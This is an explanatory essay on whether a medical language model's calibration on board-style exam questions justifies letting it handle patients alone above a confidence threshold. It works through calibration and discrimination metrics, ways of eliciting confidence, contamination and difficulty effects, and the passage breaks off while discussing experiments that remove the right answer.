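# What Exam-Question Calibration Tells Us About the Safe Clinical Deployment of AI Models

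## The claim to be tested and the measures it rests on

A language model that answers medical questions can attach a probability to each answer, called its confidence. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure calibration on board-style questions, the written cases with fixed answer options used in medical licensing and specialty exams. These questions are plentiful and have official answers, so a computer can score thousands of them.

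Much of the interest in calibration comes from its possible use in hospitals. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggested that an automated diagnosis system should pass control to human doctors when its confidence is low. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of how to test medical language models, makes this a general standard, under which a safe system acts only when it can meet a target risk and otherwise defers. This design is called selective deferral. The model answers some cases itself (the accepted cases) and passes the rest to a clinician (the deferred cases). The share of cases it answers is its coverage.

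Systems that either act or hand the case to a doctor are already in use. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) described Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions for Utah residents and transfers the patient to a doctor when a request needs more attention. In July 2026 doctors still reviewed every renewal, but the company expected to drop that review soon. By October, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the state had gone further with a one-year programme in which an AI system examines people with mild-to-moderate acne and prescribes without direct human oversight. The evidence behind these programmes is in dispute. When Perrone reported, the only publication on Doctronic's technology was a company paper in which its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. Eric Bressman, a physician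 at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

Suppose a vendor shows a hospital a chart on which a model's confidence almost perfectly matches its accuracy on board-style questions. The vendor asks the hospital to let the model handle patients by itself whenever its confidence is above 90%.

### From an exam result to a safe system

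The vendor's argument runs through four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The model is calibrated on the exam. Testing this takes the model's confidence and score on many questions that it cannot have seen in training. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of four open models on the Spanish residency exam, reports results on older exams, whose questions have circulated for years, separately from results on the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models had come out.

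2. Therefore it is calibrated on patients. Only confidence and outcomes from real encounters can test this, scored against a reference diagnosis, which is whatever diagnosis the scorers treat as true (a chart review, for instance, where the exam had an answer key). Evidence on performance gives some reason for doubt, though it does not measure confidence. Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models and found a correlation of 0.59 between benchmark scores and clinical performance, well below the correlations among the benchmarks themselves. Medical Economics (2026) reported that models handled fewer than half of the tasks in BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text.

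3. Therefore a confidence threshold catches the errors. The evidence here is a count of confident errors, the wrong answers whose confidence is high enough for the model to keep the case. Their severity matters too. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts only wrong answers that carry a high-risk or unsafe label and a confidence of at least 0.80, then repeats the count at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.99. The count has to cover individual diseases as well as the total, since Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that low overall calibration error in intensive-care models concealed severe miscalibration on single conditions.

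4. Therefore the model and the clinicians together are safe. This calls for a study of the whole arrangement: how many cases the clinicians receive, what they do with them, and whether patients come to less harm than before. A cautious model can fail here as well. The head of Utah's AI office told Perrone that Doctronic often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, which protects the individual patient but uses up the time that the system was supposed to save.

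The vendor's chart is direct evidence only for the exam claim. How much it supports the later claims depends partly on what the exam questions are like.

### What a board-style question leaves out

The National Board of Medical Examiners, which works on the United States licensing exams, publishes a guide for people who write these questions (NBME, 2021). One sample question describes a 32-year-old man with four days of worsening weakness in his arms and legs. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago, his sensation is intact, and he has no tendon reflexes. The question asks which of five diagnoses is most likely. The keyed answer, the one option that earns the mark, is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often follows an infection. The other four diagnoses are possible but less likely, and according to the guide, experts should agree on that.

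Several of the guide's rules make such a question different from a consultation. The case text must include every relevant fact, whereas in a clinic someone has to get the facts from the patient, and much of the skill is knowing what to ask. Question writers should not make the reader judge whether a patient is telling the truth. They should prefer common or potentially catastrophic problems to rare diseases, and should be wary of copying real patients, who tend to be complicated and have misleading findings. The guide allows some atypical features in specialist exams. It also advises against "none of the above", so the right answer is normally on the list.

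Exam questions also usually allow no follow-up, whereas a doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask the patient to come back. The guide does describe linked sets of two or three questions in which a case unfolds over time, but the question writer chooses what information comes next, and the case continues the same way for every candidate, whatever they answered before.

All of this makes the exam fair, but it also makes it easier than practice in ways that may not show in a calibration figure. The guide gives an example from past licensing exams, which asked about the same childhood kidney disease in three forms: a bare question, a short case and a longer case with more of the raw findings. Among the top fifth of candidates, 98% or 99% answered correctly each time. Among the bottom fifth, the share fell from 90% to 82% to 66%. These candidates were people, and a strong model may behave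 like the top fifth. But if a model's accuracy fell as the bottom fifth's did while its confidence stayed at 90%, it would be well calibrated on the bare question and overconfident by 24 percentage points on the long case.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model's measured confidence depends on the method used. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares three common methods on multiple-choice questions. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option, relative to the other letters. Verbalised confidence is a percentage the model states when asked. Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers that match the most common answer. The three can give different numbers for the same question, so a calibration result applies only to the model and method tested. This matters for the hospital because clinical cases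 do not come with lettered options. If the vendor's chart used the probabilities of the letters A to E, the model will need another source of confidence on the ward, and the chart does not show how well calibrated that source is.

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Nobody can check this at every value of *p* with finitely many answers, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point based on a dozen answers looks the same as one based on a thousand.

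The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, and bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of them, with accuracy accₘ and mean confidence confₘ. A perfect score is zero. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

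The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p*ᵢ of each answer and its outcome *c*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Some papers instead sum the squared differences over all answer options. This gives a scale from 0 to 2, and scores on the two scales are not comparable.

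Discrimination is a separate property from calibration and describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

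### One hundred answers by hand

Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.625 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6.600 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 5.400 |

The model gets 75 answers right and is overconfident at every level. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives

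ECE = 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.085.

For the Brier score, each of the 45 right answers in the top row contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each of the 5 wrong ones contributes (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The row's total is 4.625, almost all of it from the five confident errors. The three rows add up to 16.625, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of about 0.166.

The AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,131 of these pairs and ties in 513. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,131 + 256.5) / 1,875 = 0.74.

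The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score into parts due to calibration and discrimination. If the model had put 0.75 on every answer, its score would have been 0.1875. Sorting the answers into groups with different accuracies (the resolution) subtracts 0.03, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy (the reliability error) add 0.00875, which gives 0.166 again. In this example, the sorting changes the score more than three times as much as the miscalibration does, but ECE measures only the miscalibration.

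### Temperature scaling

Vendors can often repair a poor ECE cheaply. A model produces a raw score *z* for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If four options have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 0.83. A temperature of *T* = 2 lowers this to 0.58. Temperatures above 1 move the probabilities towards an even split, while those below 1 move them towards certainty. The chosen answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers pick *T* using a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues found this method surprisingly effective on image and text classifiers, but they assume that those questions come from the same distribution as the ones the model will be used on later. Fitting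 a temperature on exam questions and then using it on patients breaks that assumption.

The method also does little for discrimination. With two options, scaling preserves the order of confidences across questions, and with more options it can change the order only somewhat, as a by-product. Grimbly points out that any recalibration that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged, and the experiments support this. On general-knowledge questions in African languages, models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the questions. Recalibration reduced the ECE but did not change that share.

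### Why a low ECE cannot support deferral alone

If the model's confidence in each of the same 100 answers is replaced with 0.75, all the answers fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE drops from 0.085 to exactly zero, which is an improvement by this measure. But right and wrong answers now have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the Brier score worsens from 0.166 to 0.1875.

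With the original confidences, the hospital can set a threshold of 0.90, accept 50 cases with 5 errors among them, and send the other 20 errors to a clinician. With the constant confidence, it can only defer every case by setting the threshold above 0.75, or accept every case, including all 25 errors, by setting it below.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this trick on a real image classifier. They replaced all of its confidences with a single average, estimated on separate data, and compared the result with temperature scaling. The constant had the same accuracy and a much better ECE (0.0018 against 0.026), but a worse Brier score, summed over all the image categories (0.275 against 0.220). A comparison using only accuracy and ECE would therefore have ranked the useless confidence first, and they found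 that much of the influential literature gives those two figures the most prominence.

Real models can also have low calibration error while their confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, though the problem is less extreme than in a model with constant confidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested a small model that had an ECE of 0.042 on Arabic exam questions after temperature scaling, but an AUROC of only 0.58. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. Agreement across repeated answers still had more than twice the resolution of verbalised confidence, although the pooled figures come from a different set of questions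 for each signal.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Halving every confidence in the worked example leaves the AUROC at 0.74, but the confidences no longer match how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that the method with the best discrimination was among the worst calibrated on several models. It recommends choosing for discrimination when setting a threshold for abstention (declining to answer), and for calibration when clinicians will see the confidence figure. The vendor's proposal needs both, because the hospital would use the 90% as an estimate of risk and as a filter.

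High accuracy makes a low ECE even easier to achieve. The best general-purpose model in a recent comparison answered 97.4% of US licensing questions correctly, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. A model with that accuracy could give every answer 100% confidence and still have an ECE of 0.026. Its 26 errors per thousand answers would all pass the hospital's threshold.

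## Reading a calibration result from exam questions

A reader of the vendor's chart first needs to know how the vendor measured the model's confidence. The measure can come from token probability, the model's stated confidence, agreement across repeated answers, or a probe of the model's internal activity. The choice of method can determine whether the model appears well calibrated.

### Getting a number out of the model

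A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the tester stops the model where the next token should be an option letter and records the probability of each option letter. Most testers then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.

This method takes one run per question, but it is sensitive to format. Mariya measured how much of the probability fell on the option letters before rescaling. For one small model, Qwen, that share ranged from 26% to 100% depending on how the prompt ended. Another model, Jais, often answered Arabic questions with Arabic letters. Counting only Latin letters missed about half of the probability and changed the chosen option on 35% of the questions, but barely affected overall accuracy and calibration.

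Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers, as many current models do. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to use these probabilities but found that reasoning distorts them. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes very likely to follow, even if the model expressed doubts earlier. The probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat its conclusion. Some vendors also withhold token probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models for this reason.

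The tester can instead ask the model how sure it is. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for an answer letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Other researchers get the answer first, then send it back with the question and ask the model to rate its confidence in that answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a range of probabilities.

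The meaning of a model's confidence score depends on how the question is worded. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked for confidence on a scale from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain") and divided the score by 100 to get a probability. But a model that replies "80" on this scale has not necessarily estimated that such answers are right 80% of the time. Boie and colleagues accept that models may use the scale differently, so part of the difference between two models could come from how they express confidence.

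Models also tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length. If most answers have one of three or four confidence values, a hospital has only three or four useful thresholds.

A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and measure how far the answers agree. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, did this 20 times for each case. They give an example in which a model picks option A 12 times, with an average stated confidence of 80%, and option B 8 times, with an average of 90%. There are at least four ways to turn these replies into a confidence for A:

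- The average stated confidence is 80%.
- The share of the replies is 12/20, or 60%.
- A score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, is 1 − *H*/log₂*k*, where *k* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy in bits. With five options this gives 1 − 0.971/2.322, or 58%.
- The Top Weighted Score multiplies the share of replies by the average stated confidence, giving 48%.

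At most one of these scores can match how often such answers are right. The entropy score was not designed to be a probability. It is zero when the replies are spread evenly over five options, although a pure guess would be right 20% of the time.

Agreement between runs cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because 20 identical wrong answers count as 100% confidence. Some of this consistency can come from the model favoring one position in the list of options. Jais chose option C on 60% of the Arabic questions, though the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. Testoni and Calixto therefore shuffled the options before each run in *Mind the Gap* (2025).

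The last method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Researchers train the probe on activity recorded while the model answers questions with known answers. They need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service rarely have. A probe trained on exam questions may also fail on patient cases, for the same reason that a temperature fitted on exam questions may.

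Testoni and Calixto used a related method that needs only the model's written reasoning. They measured the reasoning's length, counted its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait", and fitted a regression on these features to predict whether the answer was right. They trained the regression on 40% of the exam questions and tested it on the rest. With two reasoning models, it did almost as well as agreement over ten runs but needed only one run per question.

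### Results on exam questions since 2023

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported an early, encouraging result. GPT-4 answered about 2,500 official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam with a single letter, and the token probability of that letter was taken as its confidence. Answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Nori and colleagues suggested that calibration may improve as models grow. The conditions were close to ideal for token probability, since the options were fixed and the model wrote no reasoning first.

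Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 US licensing questions. Stated confidence was high in every model, with medians between 90 and 100, and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better in every model, with an AUROC ranging from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

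The GPT-4o results show why a calibration chart is a poor guide to choosing a method for measuring confidence. Stated confidence and token probability both had an average calibration error below 10%, and their Brier scores were almost the same (0.10 and 0.09). But their AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.87, a large difference for a hospital that wants to defer doubtful cases.

Token probability could have supported a fairly good deferral rule on this exam. At the threshold that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, the model would have answered about 72% of the questions itself and got 2% of those wrong. However, Bentegeac and colleagues tuned that threshold to these same questions, and it rounded to 100%. The vendor's threshold of 90% would have let through at least as many errors, and probably more.

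Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The models wrote out their reasoning on most questions, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues told theirs to add no comment. That may well explain why the two results differ somewhat, since written reasoning raises token probabilities.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found stated confidence even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It tested 12 models on 655 exam questions from five specialties and two rewordings of each, 1,965 in total. Averaged over the models, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 5.4 percentage points. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. The three versions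 of each question test much the same knowledge, so they provide less evidence than 1,965 separate questions would, but an average gap of under two points is too small to be useful anyway.

A deferral rule based on such confidence figures would catch few errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four models on 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam and counted a stated confidence of 8 or more as high. Gemini 2.0 Pro got 32 questions wrong, 30 of them with high confidence. A rule that deferred every answer below 8 would have sent a nurse three questions, including only two of the 32 errors.

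Newer models do better on average calibration. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large public collection of medical exam questions, and measured calibration from the confidence each model stated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, while the older GPT-4o had 0.127. More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094.

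Boie and colleagues go too far when they say that an ECE of 0.10 translates into at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that is always right and always states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10, so researchers have to count confident errors directly.

### One model, several verdicts

Han and colleagues applied several methods to the same models and the same 94 multiple-choice quiz cases, which came with images from a Korean ultrasound society. These cases were much harder for the models than the licensing questions, and even the best model got only about three-quarters right. Each cell below gives the ECE (lower is better) and then the AUROC (higher is better).

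| Source of the confidence | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the first reply | 0.208 / 0.53 | 0.176 / 0.72 | 0.340 / 0.71 |
| Share of 20 replies | 0.168 / 0.79 | 0.206 / 0.74 | 0.304 / 0.67 |
| Entropy score | 0.119 / 0.78 | 0.140 / 0.76 | 0.266 / 0.67 |
| Top Weighted Score | 0.122 / 0.83 | 0.098 / 0.77 | 0.192 / 0.68 |

Gemini's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but agreement between its replies separated them well. With Claude, the confidence stated in the first reply had the highest AUROC and the worst ECE. For GPT-5, the choice of method could double the ECE. A vendor could report only the most favorable row of results without stating anything false.

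The Top Weighted Score did best overall, and Han and colleagues recommend hybrid methods of this kind. However, part of its calibration advantage may come simply from reporting lower confidence. The score multiplies two numbers that are at most 1, so it can never be higher than either of them, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence usually improves its ECE. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for GPT-5's best ECE runs from 0.074 to 0.211, which includes its ECE under every other method in the table.

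Even two ways of asking for a percentage can lead to opposite conclusions. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a single confidence rating for its answer, the median rating was at least 90 and its accuracy was 89%. When Omar and colleagues asked it to divide 100% among the options, its average confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 74%, so it looked underconfident by 11 points. The two studies also used different questions, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, readers can't check a claim that GPT-4o is overconfident without knowing the prompt.

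### Averages that hide specialties

A single figure for a whole exam can hide large differences between subjects. Boie and colleagues found that the average ECE across the six models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for questions about social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. They suggest that the social and preventive medicine questions may have less clear-cut answers, but they did not control for difficulty.

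Some of this spread is noise. Boie and colleagues used 100 questions per specialty, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in the long run. The number of right answers in a sample of 100 will still differ from 90 by two or three on average, giving an ECE of about 0.024. If its answers fall into four bins of 25 with similar accuracy, the expected ECE is about 0.05. So the skin result is roughly what perfect calibration would produce, while the result for preventive medicine looks like a real problem. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is small enough to be noise.

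Testoni and Calixto examined both specialty and question type, using 1,810 questions and ten open models. They measured confidence mainly by agreement because it had done best in their overall comparison and in earlier work on open-ended cases. Most methods that need only one run did poorly on both calibration and discrimination.

No model was best on every subject and measure. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy, about 89%, but was less well calibrated than Llama-3.1-70B, which got about 85% right. Questions about procedures and operations were especially hard. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, answered the most of these correctly (72%), but its confidence on them had the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on procedures would therefore get the least useful warning of its mistakes on them.

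The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC overall, although it was one of the least accurate and worst calibrated. A weak model makes many mistakes on questions where its answers vary from run to run, which makes those mistakes easy to spot. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but it may make them consistently, so they are harder to spot. When Bentegeac and colleagues used token probability and stated confidence instead, more accurate models had higher AUROCs. AUROCs should not be used to compare models without their error rates, because a model that gets half the questions wrong will have to defer most of its cases even if its discrimination is excellent.

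Mariya's results show that correcting a model's average confidence can still leave its confidence scores poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen gave more than 99% confidence on 69% of the English questions, and only 66% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in each combination of model and language. But Jais still had an AUROC of 0.60 at best. After scaling, 98% of its Arabic answers fell into two neighbouring bins with confidence of about 30%, roughly how often it was right.

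Qwen's confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 in English, but after scaling it ranged only from about 0.27 to 0.83. With its 90% threshold, the hospital would have accepted most of Qwen's answers before scaling, including hundreds of errors, and practically none afterward.

### Harder questions bring more overconfidence

Difficulty probably explains part of the variation between exams. Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of non-medical questions and asked them to state their confidence. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and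 call it the hard-easy effect.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which they could change the difficulty alone. Each model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the person's age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

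The explanation is mostly statistical. Harder questions lower a model's accuracy, but they may not lower its confidence enough to match. If so, the model will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. These errors cancel at some difficulty in between, and the model will look calibrated on an exam near that difficulty.

The medical results fit this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.060 on the MedMCQA questions, where it got 89% right, and 0.340 on the ultrasound cases, where its first replies were right 49% of the time. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.176 as its accuracy fell from 91% to 67%. All four ECEs use the models' stated confidence. The comparison is rough because the ultrasound cases included images, the prompts differed, and Boie and colleagues averaged their ECEs over specialties.

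Reasoning models may be less prone to the effect. On the life-expectancy test, their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their overconfidence rose much less with difficulty. It is hard to say how far this applies to medicine, because the life-expectancy prompt includes the margin of error, which makes the difficulty nearly explicit, while a clinical case that looks routine may turn out to be hard. The three models in the table above were all reasoning models, and their stated confidence was still far from calibrated.

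A good result on licensing questions therefore gives the hospital little information about the cases it would most like to have flagged. The vendor should show calibration separately for easy and hard questions, and should define difficulty by something other than the model's own mistakes, such as the share of human candidates who answered correctly. Grouping questions by whether the model got them right would automatically make it look overconfident on the "hard" ones.

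### Questions the model may have seen before

A language model's training text may include published exam questions. Memorised answers raise accuracy and can also make the model look better calibrated at high confidence.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of them right with 98% confidence. It answers the other 700 with 95% confidence and 88% accuracy. A chart of all 1,000 answers shows an average confidence of 95.9% and an accuracy of 91.6%, a gap of about 4 points. The gap is 7 points on the 700 unseen questions, which are the only ones comparable to a new patient's case.

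Nori and colleagues looked for leakage by testing whether GPT-4 could reproduce the exam questions. A close match would be strong evidence that the model had seen a question. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public reading test, almost word for word 17% of the time, but it never reached a 50% match on the licensing questions, which were also behind a paywall. This is reassuring but not conclusive because, as Nori and colleagues point out, a model may have seen a question even if it can't reproduce it.

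As another check, Han and colleagues compared accuracy on 72 cases published before February 2025 with accuracy on 22 published later and found no significant difference. With only 22 later cases, however, the test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. They also compared only accuracy, so they would not have detected a change in confidence. The separate results for the 2025 Spanish residency exam are cleaner evidence because that exam is newer than all the models tested on it.

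The MedMCQA questions used by Boie and colleagues have been public since 2022, years before most of the models they tested. The models' ECEs may therefore be somewhat too low, though measuring by how much would require new questions. The vendor should give the date of each question and the model's training cutoff, and plot the questions published after the cutoff separately. Rewriting questions so that a memorised answer is no longer correct is a more demanding test.

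### Which version of the model?

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give replies that people rate highly. This post-training can change the model's confidence. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer assured answers, training on their ratings may teach a model to state higher confidence than it should.

There is little direct evidence from medical exams on how post-training affects calibration. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 before post-training scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the released version, but this comparison covered accuracy, not calibration. Boie and colleagues suspect that differences in post-training explain why some vendors' models are better calibrated than others, but they did not test this.

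A calibration chart applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions and settings, and the product name alone doesn't identify that version. Bentegeac and colleagues ran their main tests of GPT-4o in May and June 2024, while Han and colleagues used a version dated November 2024. If the vendor updates the model, adds instructions to the prompt or changes how long it reasons, someone needs to repeat the measurement. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. The results above cannot replace a test of the version the hospital would buy.

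### Too few errors to judge

As models get better at exams, the exams become less useful for studying their mistakes. A model that scores 95% on 1,000 questions makes only 50 errors, and all the chart's evidence about confident errors comes from those 50.

Suppose that 850 of the answers have a confidence above the hospital's threshold and 25 of these are wrong. The error rate among accepted answers is 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 2.0% to 4.3%. That may be precise enough for a first look. But if the questions cover 20 specialties equally, each averages only about 42 accepted answers and one or two errors. A specialty with no errors among its 42 could still have a true error rate of nearly 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the vendor would need about 300 accepted answers in that specialty with no errors.

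Measures of discrimination are also less precise when a model makes few errors. GPT-4o made about 280 errors in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, and the AUROC of its token probability had an interval of about 0.02 on either side. With 50 errors the margin would be closer to 0.05, enough to make a mediocre method hard to distinguish from a fairly good one. The nurse exam study is an extreme case. The reported link between Gemini 2.0 Pro's confidence and its accuracy was statistically significant (*P* = .049), but only three of the model's 237 answers had less than high confidence.

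Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at this level. If one key in a hundred is wrong, a strong model could lose 10 marks for correct answers. Those would be a fifth of its 50 apparent errors, and many would probably be high-confidence answers. The vendor should have specialists review each confident error before drawing conclusions, which is manageable with only 50 errors in total.

More questions would help, provided they are new and the vendor reports the number of answers and errors in every bin. A harder exam would produce errors faster, but because of the hard-easy effect, a model's calibration on questions it gets 60% right may not hold on questions it gets 95% right, or vice versa.

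## Checking confidence when the right answer or key facts are missing

After the exam itself, the easiest test of the vendor's model reuses the same questions. The tester removes a feature typical of exams, such as the guarantee that the right answer is on the list, and checks whether the model's confidence falls as it should. This needs no patients, and a computer can create and score most of the altered questions.

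The vendor's chart only describes how the model does when the right answer is listed. More generally,

$$P(\text{answer right}) = P(\text{right answer listed}) \times P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{right answer listed})$$

The first factor is 1 on the exam because the options always include the right answer. Suppose the hospital has the model choose from a menu of diagnoses that contains the patient's true diagnosis 85% of the time. Even if the patients resembled exam cases in every other way, answers that were right 95% of the time on the exam would be right about 81% of the time. To stay calibrated, the model would have to lower its confidence in these answers by about 14 points on average. Ideally, it would lower its confidence sharply when the true diagnosis was missing and keep it the same otherwise.

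### Deleting the right answer

Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answers in MedQA, a set of US licensing-style questions, with "None of the other answers". Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *CLEAR* that this lowered performance by up to 38%. They ran a much larger experiment of the same kind on 17 models, from open models with one billion parameters to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of complex real cases that ask "What would you do next?" and give four options. Each open model answered 1,200 questions from each set, and the two OpenAI models answered 400.

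Guo, Yan and colleagues made several versions of each question. Each version had one to three wrong options (up to four in MedQA), plus either the right answer or "None of the above", which the model was supposed to choose after ruling out the other options. The table gives the results for the JAMA cases when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

| JAMA cases | One wrong option | Two | Three |
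|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 picks the right answer when it is listed | 90.0% | 83.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.2 picks "None of the above" when it is not | 83.8% | 63.0% | 50.7% |
| Average of 17 models, right answer listed | 71.1% | 59.3% | 52.5% |
| Average of 17 models, right answer not listed | 55.8% | 36.8% | 26.0% |

With three wrong options, GPT-5.2 answered about 314 of the 400 questions correctly when the right answer was listed, but rejected every option on only about 203 when it was missing. So on at least 111 of the questions it had answered correctly, it chose a wrong option when the right answer was missing. It probably got many of those 111 right by picking the option that looked best, which works on an exam but gives no protection when that option is wrong.

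The 50.7% probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. If the best next step is missing from a list, one of the remaining options may still be a reasonable second choice. The scoring counts every such choice as wrong. Guo, Yan and colleagues did not examine how close the wrong options were to the right one.

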